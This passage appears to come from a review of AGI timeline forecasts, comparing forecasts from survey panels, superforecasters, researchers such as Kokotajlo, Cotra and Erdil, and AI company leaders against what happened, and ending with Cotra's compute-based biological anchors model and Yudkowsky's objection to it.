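80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the full question both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because it requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which an AI could fail to do even if it could do most office work. It is too lax because it doesn't test whether the AI can carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four conditions and be of little use in automating research. The forecasters are also probably not typical, because people who choose to forecast AI in their spare time tend to think it is important.

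### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small forecasting team with an exceptional record, and many of its members are superforecasters. According to Hadshar, in January 2023 the team gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. 80,000 Hours reports about 28% for 2030. The team defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts.

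Superforecasters in the XPT gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, while Samotsvety gave 31%, in forecasts made less than three months apart. The definitions differ, and only Samotsvety had seen ChatGPT, but neither difference seems enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. The XPT had more people and paid them for good forecasts. Samotsvety's members had probably thought about AI for longer and knew more about it, though an interest in AI may also have drawn them to the team. Given how the XPT's AI questions turned out, knowledge of AI looks more important than the XPT's size and incentives.

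Samotsvety's forecast isn't fully independent of other forecasts of short timelines, however. Eli Lifland, one of its leaders, later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The XPT teams cited Metaculus, Cotra and the AI Impacts survey in their written arguments. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates across several methods as a stronger signal than a shift in any one method. They are right, but forecasters who read each other's work provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would.

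### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 FRI began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Most questions concern outcomes that can be checked, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

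In spring 2026 LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster's date is 2047.

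These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Experts first estimated the chance that most LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. Multiplying the 80% by the probabilities attached to those dates gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, so the chance before 2029 must be well under 20%. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people. Even so, "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates what they said.

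In the 2026 answers to this survey, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. In the XPT, they had forecast "advanced AI" 14 years later than the experts, while in LEAP they forecast AGI three years earlier. The participants and definitions changed between the two, so the exact numbers shouldn't be compared too closely.

### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In LEAP's first report, FRI described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. FRI reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would be closest to this scenario.

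The question had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" when they looked back at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this matters. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer, under the squared-error scoring that FRI used, is the average vote share:

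0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Her answer is 36% even though her belief is 23%, and another scoring rule would produce a different answer again. The question was also three and a half pages long, so many panelists probably just gave the probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel said he had done so, but it is now impossible to tell which question each person was answering.

FRI corrected the wording in its report. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but FRI can count votes and score the forecasts. He also said that the report's main findings didn't depend on this question. That seems fair to the report as a whole, but the 23% was the closest it came to an expert probability of superhuman AI by 2030, and it can't be used as one. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the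 problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario had household robots loading dishwashers by 2030, an ambitious baseline that may have pulled answers towards faster progress. The correction doesn't address this objection.

### How the groups did in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared what several groups had forecast over the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only company leaders had overestimated it, and only slightly.

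| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
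| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The size of the error varies a lot. The superforecasters were about five months late on revenue, and most forecasters were about eight months late on task length. On FrontierMath, even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, hadn't expected a score in the nineties until 2030. LEAP's experts gave AI only a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but the apparent solution came in September 2026.

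Todd says he underestimated AI progress because of two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. When a score is low and doubling at a steady pace, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so an AI that scores almost nothing on a test may be only a few doublings from scoring 50%.

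Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by this point. Their success is only weak evidence about the five-year claim, which doesn't depend on how widely AI is used.

Todd's comparison covers only a handful of questions over 18 months, and several of them measure nearly the same thing, which is how well language models solve problems with checkable answers. He also isn't a neutral judge, since he published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and joined the LEAP panel that August. He does report his own misses, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion that may prove too high.

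We also can't tell how many years off a forecaster is about AGI from how much they underestimated progress on benchmarks. LEAP's panelists had already seen many of these surprises when they gave their dates in spring 2026. They had raised their estimates of the impact AI would have by 2040 since summer 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts, but the median expert still put AGI in 2050. They may have been underestimating AI again, or thought that AI could solve nearly every problem on a mathematics test and still be decades away from doing every office job.

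## What individual researchers and company leaders predicted

A pooled forecast does not show why each forecaster chose their dates, but some researchers debated theirs in public and named the evidence that would change their minds. The most useful of these debates took place in November 2023, between three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question and whose median dates spanned 36 years.

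### Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil

*AI Timelines* is a three-hour written conversation, hosted by Habryka, between Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch, which studies trends in AI). Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely, whether or not employers had replaced anyone. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

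Later in the conversation, each of them estimated the chance of AGI by 2027, then about four years away. The table shows those estimates beside the probabilities that the constant-risk formula gives for their medians.

| | Median for remote jobs | Formula, within 5 years | Formula, within 4 years | Own chance of AGI by 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 58% | 50% | 50% |
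| Cotra | 13 years | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Erdil | 40 years | 8% | 7% | 6% |

The formula fits their early years well, although AGI and the remote-jobs milestone aren't quite the same thing. It fits less well elsewhere. Cotra gave the remote-jobs milestone a 25% chance within three or four years, where the formula gives 15 to 19%. She expected companies to raise spending on a single training run to tens of billions of dollars in that time. Further growth would then have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. She therefore put the yearly risk higher at the start than later, contrary to the usual argument that the first few years are the safest.

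Erdil's distribution had a much longer tail. He gave a one in three chance that the milestone was more than 75 years away, compared with 27% from the formula, and a one in five chance that it was more than 175 years away, compared with 5%. He thought there was about an even chance that forecasts based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and in that case he would have agreed with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear route to AGI and defaulted to the wait he would expect for a technology that nobody has a concrete plan for.

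An AI that could do remote jobs would still be far from godlike. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, so his view directly contradicted the claim that superhuman AI was at least five years away. Erdil disagreed with him even more about what would follow than about when AI could do remote jobs. Habryka also asked when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy, and *AI Timelines* gives Erdil's median as 2177.

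### Where they disagreed

In-context learning is an AI's ability to pick up something new from what it reads during a task, without further training. Cotra thought AI was far worse at this than people and wasn't improving much. Given a few English sentences with French translations, GPT-3 would translate the next one, but it had already learned both languages in training and used the examples only to identify the task. Kokotajlo replied that GPT-4 was much better at in-context learning, and Cotra agreed that people could teach it new games. Erdil had heard that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe, and he worried that employers would keep running into gaps like that.

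None of them thought this weakness ruled out transformative AI. Cotra expected engineers to get round it, for example by having an AI write down lessons and look them up later, but she thought this would take larger models and more tedious work than Kokotajlo allowed for. She also argued that almost any doubt has to lengthen a forecast as short as four years. That's fair, because a date so close has little room to move earlier. But the argument only supports a later median, and Cotra's own doubts left her probability for the next few years at about half of Kokotajlo's, which still wasn't close to zero.

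Transfer to unfamiliar tasks mattered more to Erdil. Human brains evolved on the savannah and can still run companies, and he and Cotra both doubted that AI would generalise nearly that well within a few years. Another participant described a hypothetical AI, trained on platform games and a few other genres, that became decent at a first-person shooter, a genre new to it, after about an hour. Erdil said this result would probably move him substantially towards the others' views.

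Cotra thought AI could transform research without this ability. She said a company could train an AI engineer directly on the work it needed, and compared the result to a grizzly bear's instinct for catching salmon. Kokotajlo agreed. This is a good answer for programming, where examples are plentiful and a computer can check much of the result. It is weaker for 99% of remote jobs, many of which involve unfamiliar clients and unwritten rules. Erdil's doubt has held up better than his predicted dates. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between tidy and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

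Kokotajlo's short timeline depended on AI speeding up AI research. He worked on one of OpenAI's model-building teams and thought it could go about ten times faster with AI engineers that thought at ten times human speed. Habryka objected that recent progress had come mostly from more computing power, which extra engineers can't supply. Kokotajlo answered that roughly half had come from better algorithms. On that split, if the algorithmic half goes ten times faster and the other half doesn't change, the total rate becomes

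0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the old one.

Habryka's objection reduces the speed-up but doesn't eliminate it. The doubtful assumption is that researchers could find improvements ten times faster without more computers to test them on. Cotra expected a tenfold gain eventually, but only after companies had spent some time fitting the first AI engineers into their work. Erdil thought that even in ten years AI might lose track of long tasks and lack a researcher's sense of which ideas were promising.

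They spent less time on delays caused by governments and cautious companies. Kokotajlo had assumed a delay of no more than a year, though he hoped for several. Cotra expected regulation and companies' fear of bad publicity to slow AI as they would any important technology. Erdil worried more about factors he hadn't thought of than about these in particular. A delay affects a short forecast far more than a long one. Adding three years to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians lowers Kokotajlo's five-year chance from 58% to about 39%, but lowers Erdil's by less than one percentage point.

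Their last disagreement was about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil treated it as a multiplier on the whole forecast. Kokotajlo thought it applied when people imagine a series of steps and forget what could go wrong, but not when they extend a trend. People projecting decades of steady improvement in computer chips, for example, don't halve the slope to be safe. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, and had already doubled the wait to reach his forecast of 2027.

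The distinction is sound, but much of Kokotajlo's forecast relies on guesswork. Computing power follows a trend, but he had to guess how much of it would be needed to replace remote workers, partly by picturing how engineers would do it. He admitted to one mistake of this kind, which was to assume that at least one company would enthusiastically take the fastest route to AGI, when none had.

### A scenario to find out what would change their minds

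Kokotajlo sketched a scenario that ended with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. Each forecaster then estimated the chance of AGI by 2027, assuming events had followed the scenario up to a certain point.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model stronger than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
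| Mid-2024: it becomes a popular assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a colleague, and it reportedly doubles AI researchers' output | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's estimate rises fairly evenly because she found the whole story plausible and mainly doubted its speed. Erdil's jumps from 30% to 95% in one step. He took that step to mean AI could do almost all the work of running an AI company, which he would already count as AGI. He said he might hardly raise his estimate if AI could do only the research. So even if AI had taken over a company's research, he and Kokotajlo could still have disagreed about whether AGI was close.

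### How the dialogue held up

In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that the discussion had held up fairly well and that most of its arguments were still live. He thought Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024. But progress was much faster than in the future Erdil had described as typical of his expectations. In that future, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after five years, and a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year after ten. OpenAI earned $4 billion in 2024, and if its revenue kept tripling each year as usual, it would reach about $30 billion in 2026. AI won the gold medal in July 2025, less than two years after the discussion.

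Greenblatt placed himself at the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 views, which is about seven years for medians of 4 and 13 years.

Cotra said she had moved to roughly the same position. Around the time of the dialogue, she had begun funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to need two or three years to reach top scores, but it now looked likely to take half as long. One reader objected that in an official evaluation, models had failed every attempt at almost all the cybersecurity tasks that took people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that typical specialists would probably need much longer. Cotra also saw reason for caution, because she had expected a working assistant that could book flights and restaurants before AI could do hour-long programming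 tasks, and she still didn't have one.

Erdil cut his median forecast from 40 years to 30, mainly because of revenue. He didn't cut it further because AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he had expected.

In 2026, Kokotajlo judged that the world was between the third and fourth stages of his scenario, closer to the fourth. Erdil replied that the world looked like the fastest 20–25% of the futures he had imagined in 2023, but that it would have had to look like the fastest 10% for him to raise his estimate from 6% to 30%. A participant in the same discussion found that the scenario fitted well if every wait in it was 1.7 times as long, which supports treating Hofstadter's law as a multiplier. With the same stretch, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2028, still before 2029. But nobody has yet seen the last two stages, and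 Kokotajlo had written the scenario as a thought experiment that ran a year or two ahead of his real forecast.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also came up with a possible bet on when AI could replace the engineers Kokotajlo would need to run most of his machine-learning experiments. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports that AI can now often complete very large programming tasks if the result is easy to check. That makes Kokotajlo's side of the bet look much better than Erdil's, though experiments are harder to check than most programs.

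### Researchers who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, shortened their forecasts in 2023. Hinton, who had helped to invent modern neural networks, left Google that May and said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, gave the same range for superhuman AI that summer. Their change of mind did much to make short timelines respectable, but because their range starts at five years, it barely conflicts with the claim that superhuman AI was at least five years away.

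In a 2009 podcast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, from December 2023, he wrote that he had thought of this as radical uncertainty, but now saw that he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who predicted that things would stay much the same. The performance of large neural networks changed his mind during the pandemic, and he took a position at OpenAI to work on safety.

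Aaronson gave no new date to replace his old one. He wrote that he should have taken more seriously the chance of AI changing civilisation within a decade, and that he didn't know whether his colleagues were right to expect a plateau. This counts against confident versions of the five-year claim, as do MIRI's examples of bad forecasts. But not knowing when superhuman AI will arrive doesn't make an early arrival likely. Aaronson also acknowledged that even in hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened.

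Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, published exact figures. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Irpan compared his forecast of August 2020 with his view in January 2024:

| Chance of AGI | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

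He brought his 10% date forward by seven years but didn't change his median. He thought AGI would probably arrive soon if scaling up existing methods was enough, but would take a long time if it required ideas that nobody had yet. Recent progress had made the first possibility more likely, but it hadn't given him a better estimate of how long the second would take. A forecast with the same median and a constant yearly chance of AGI would give about 15% within five years, so his 10% was slightly cautious.

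He was also influenced by an exercise from 2020, when he tried to refute short timelines by writing the most plausible story he could in which AGI came soon. In that story, a company released an app useful enough for customers to pay for bigger models, and researchers focused on the few methods that improved with scale. At the time he thought too many things had to go right, but by 2024 all of them had. He still thought a shortage of good training data might be an obstacle, since companies were already using most of the public internet, but he expected models to generate much of what they needed.

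### What company leaders said

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest companies. In July the company said that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive "this decade". Neither statement gave a probability, and both allowed for such AI arriving after 2028.

Henshall reported in January 2024 that leaders of the main AI companies expected AGI much sooner than most AI researchers did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it could arrive within four or five years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said in August 2023 that "human-level" AI could be two or three years away.

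When Musk made his five-year forecast of AI smarter than all humans that April, he also said he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He had previously forecast full AGI for 2029. Morris points out that Musk was then trying to persuade investors to put billions into his AI company, xAI.

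The leaders became more confident over the following winter. In November 2024 Altman said that progress was continuing. In December OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems, and its results on hard science and mathematics questions surprised outsiders as well. In January 2025 Altman said "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and Amodei said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were two or three years away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had talked of ten years in the autumn, but by January he thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

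In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Amodei had described millions of copies of it working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be close to superintelligence, so this forecast was among the dated ones by company leaders that most directly challenged the five-year claim.

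Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by Greenblatt in late 2025, set out a test for Anthropic's forecast of AGI by early 2027. Powerful AI would have to be able to automate AI research almost completely, along with most scientific work and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI clearly couldn't do any of this by July 2027, the forecast would be wrong. Working backwards, Greenblatt estimated that AI would first have to make Anthropic's research engineers about 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and five times as fast by September, and then automate their work almost entirely by December. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

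### Self-interest and the record

Leaders of AI companies gain from predicting short timelines, because the promise of AGI attracts investors, staff and political attention, and a forecast that fails in three years does them little harm today. Cotra noticed that some company employees had wrongly predicted that AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2025, as one might expect from their incentives and the people around them. But people can make this mistake without a financial incentive. Henshall recalls that Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

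The forecasts whose dates have passed did badly. AI wasn't smarter than any one human at the end of 2025, at least if being smarter includes doing ordinary remote work, which AI was still failing at in April 2026. Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025, and Greenblatt concludes that it wasn't. The miss was smaller than it sounds, because Greenblatt thought AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. But the staff estimated that AI made them only 20 to 40% faster, so even a correct forecast about lines of code would have been a poor guide to the speed of research. With a few weeks of 2026 left, nobody had announced anything that met Anthropic's description of powerful AI.

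Leaders can also make a forecast come true by adopting a weaker definition of AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that executives thought the model might mark the arrival of human-level AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took Brockman's remark as a plain claim that AGI had arrived. But Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term. Taken at face value, the announcement would mean that AGI arrived a year or more earlier than Altman forecast in late 2023. That forecast is better left unscored until AI meets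 a definition of AGI that OpenAI didn't choose after making the forecast.

Self-interest nevertheless explains the whole pattern poorly. LeCun was a prominent sceptic even though he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on AI. Erdil went on to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, but his median forecast remained decades away. Cotra had no AI product to sell, yet she shortened her timelines in the same winter as the chief executives, citing public test results. On the near-term measures that Todd checked in October 2026, company leaders had overestimated progress only slightly, while people with less at stake had underestimated it by more.

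It is therefore reasonable to add a few years to a leader's forecast to account for self-interest, but not decades. Even a few years matters here, because adding three to a forecast of 2027 gives 2030, which would still be at least five years away in 2024.

### Where they stood in 2025 and 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the published forecasts of prominent researchers and company leaders, which have shifted in both directions. Most forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025, but several, including Kokotajlo and Amodei, moved to later ones during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These reversals suggest that even careful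 forecasters react strongly to the latest few models, so a small shift in anyone's median over a few months means little.

Greenblatt made a larger revision in 2026, raising his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. By then Cotra, who had moved to the testing organisation METR, was considering a far more demanding milestone, AI that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, describes her in its introduction as thinking this is nearly imminent and him as thinking it might never happen.

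Erdil expected much longer timelines than either of them. In 2025, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* put his median at about 30 to 35 years until the American economy grows by more than 5% a year. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, gives their timelines as 2045 or later. They doubted that AI research would suddenly speed itself up. Despite their dispute with Kokotajlo, they agreed with him that AI would transform the world, and they expected the economy to double every year or two eventually.

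In October 2026, Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) compares this with his remarks earlier that year. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. The change is smaller in calendar years, because his January 2025 forecast of "three to five years" meant 2028 to 2030, and the new one means late 2028 to late 2029, which is within that range. His answers between those dates weren't entirely consistent, since 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes five to ten years as his standing view until the beginning of 2026.

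Hassabis also set a high standard for AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. According to 程, researchers would give an AI only the science known before 1901 and see whether it could work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries on its own. An AI that passed would be well on the way to superhuman science. But only the last few months of 2028 fall within his predicted window, which leaves very little time for vastly superhuman AI to follow before 2029.

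Shane Legg's forecast hardly changed. Henshall reported in January 2024 that Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and Legg later gave the same odds and year for "minimal AGI". His central forecast for full AGI falls between 2031 and 2034. Legg was one of the best-known believers in short timelines, but his central dates put godlike AI more than five years away in 2024.

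## Forecasts from computing power

Cotra drew her 2023 dates partly from a calculation she had published three years earlier. It replaces the question of when AI will match people with one about computing power, which is much easier to measure. The forecaster first estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI, then projects how many a company will be able to afford in each future year, as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. The forecast is the first year in which a company can afford enough operations to train the AI.

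Better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with fewer operations. Forecasters treat this as if the company had bought more chips, and they call the adjusted total "effective compute". If the AI needs R operations, the largest training run today uses C, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then the wait in years is

t = log(R / C) / log(g).

Analysts can measure C and g fairly well. Nobody can measure R until somebody has trained the AI in question.

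### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain to guess R for transformative AI, on the grounds that the brain is the only working example of general intelligence. Her main formula is

training operations = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the number of operations the AI performs to process what a person processes in one second. P is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to set the parameters, with K and α taken from experiments on existing networks. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. H is about one second for predicting the next word, but might be months for running a research project.

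Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses. The median data requirement was about 22 trillion points. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the total is

10¹⁶ × 32 × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ operations.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the target was about 20 million times larger. A horizon of a year would make the target another million times larger. Cotra called the horizon, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

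She therefore spread her bets over several ways of reading the brain as a training run. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of her report, gives the central estimates and the weight she put on each:

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime: what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
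| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (days to decades) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: everything animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

On the other side of the calculation, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. She also assumed that, after a rapid build-up to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The calculation gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

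### Two inputs, two decades

Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply out to about 2.5-fold growth a year (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and 1.32 for algorithms). Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites later measurements by Epoch AI that put the actual growth at 10.7-fold, made up of 3.6 for raw computing power and 3.0 for algorithms. The formula for t shows how much this matters. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, effective compute reaches three of Cotra's anchors in these years:

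| Yearly growth | 10³² needed | 3 × 10³⁴ needed | 10³⁷ needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates) | 2042 | 2048 | 2055 |
| 5.6-fold (measured rate for algorithms only) | 2031 | 2035 | 2038 |
| 10.7-fold (all measured rates) | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |

This calculation is cruder than Cotra's model, because it keeps growth constant and ignores her ceilings on spending and algorithmic gains. (Alexander says Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth overall, which would change the table's 2048 to 2040.) Still, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the middle date forward by 13 years. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. A requirement 100,000 times larger delays the crossing by 13 years at Cotra's rates, but by only five at the measured rates.

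Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a study of image recognition. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because, she reasoned, researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark but not directly to an AI that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, such as AlexNet's, and hard ones.

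In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI's help with AI research and got a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's measured inputs, his version gives 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, had argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth of algorithms and hardware instead of ranges. Ranges would have given early arrival a higher probability from the start.

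Well before these corrections, Cotra (2022) revised her own forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought AI would be transformative if it could automate most machine-learning research. She had previously pictured AI that could do almost any scientist's remote work. An AI that automated machine-learning research might not need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, so a short training horizon seemed more plausible. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, an error equivalent to about two and a half years of growth at her rates.

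In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data, and that a better balance gave more ability for the same money. This should bring AI closer, but it moved Cotra's date later, because she had based the size of the model on the brain and the finding meant that a model of that size needed more data. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, readers asked how the discovery of a cheaper method could delay anything. It could do so only if AI really does need a model of the size the brain suggests.

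### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had attacked that assumption a year earlier in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He recalled that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second and predicted strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match it. In his view, the brain shows how much computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's. He argued that the computation engineers need depends on what they know and falls every year by an unknown amount.

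Yudkowsky compares Moravec's argument with one about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI became possible once people could supply a computer with 20 watts. The flaw is obvious because we know how differently brains and chips use electricity. We know much less about how they use computation, and he thinks Moravec's comparison looks better only because of this ignorance.

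Even the starting figure, the brain's computing power, is uncertain. Cotra's central estimate is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹, at least 100,000 times higher.

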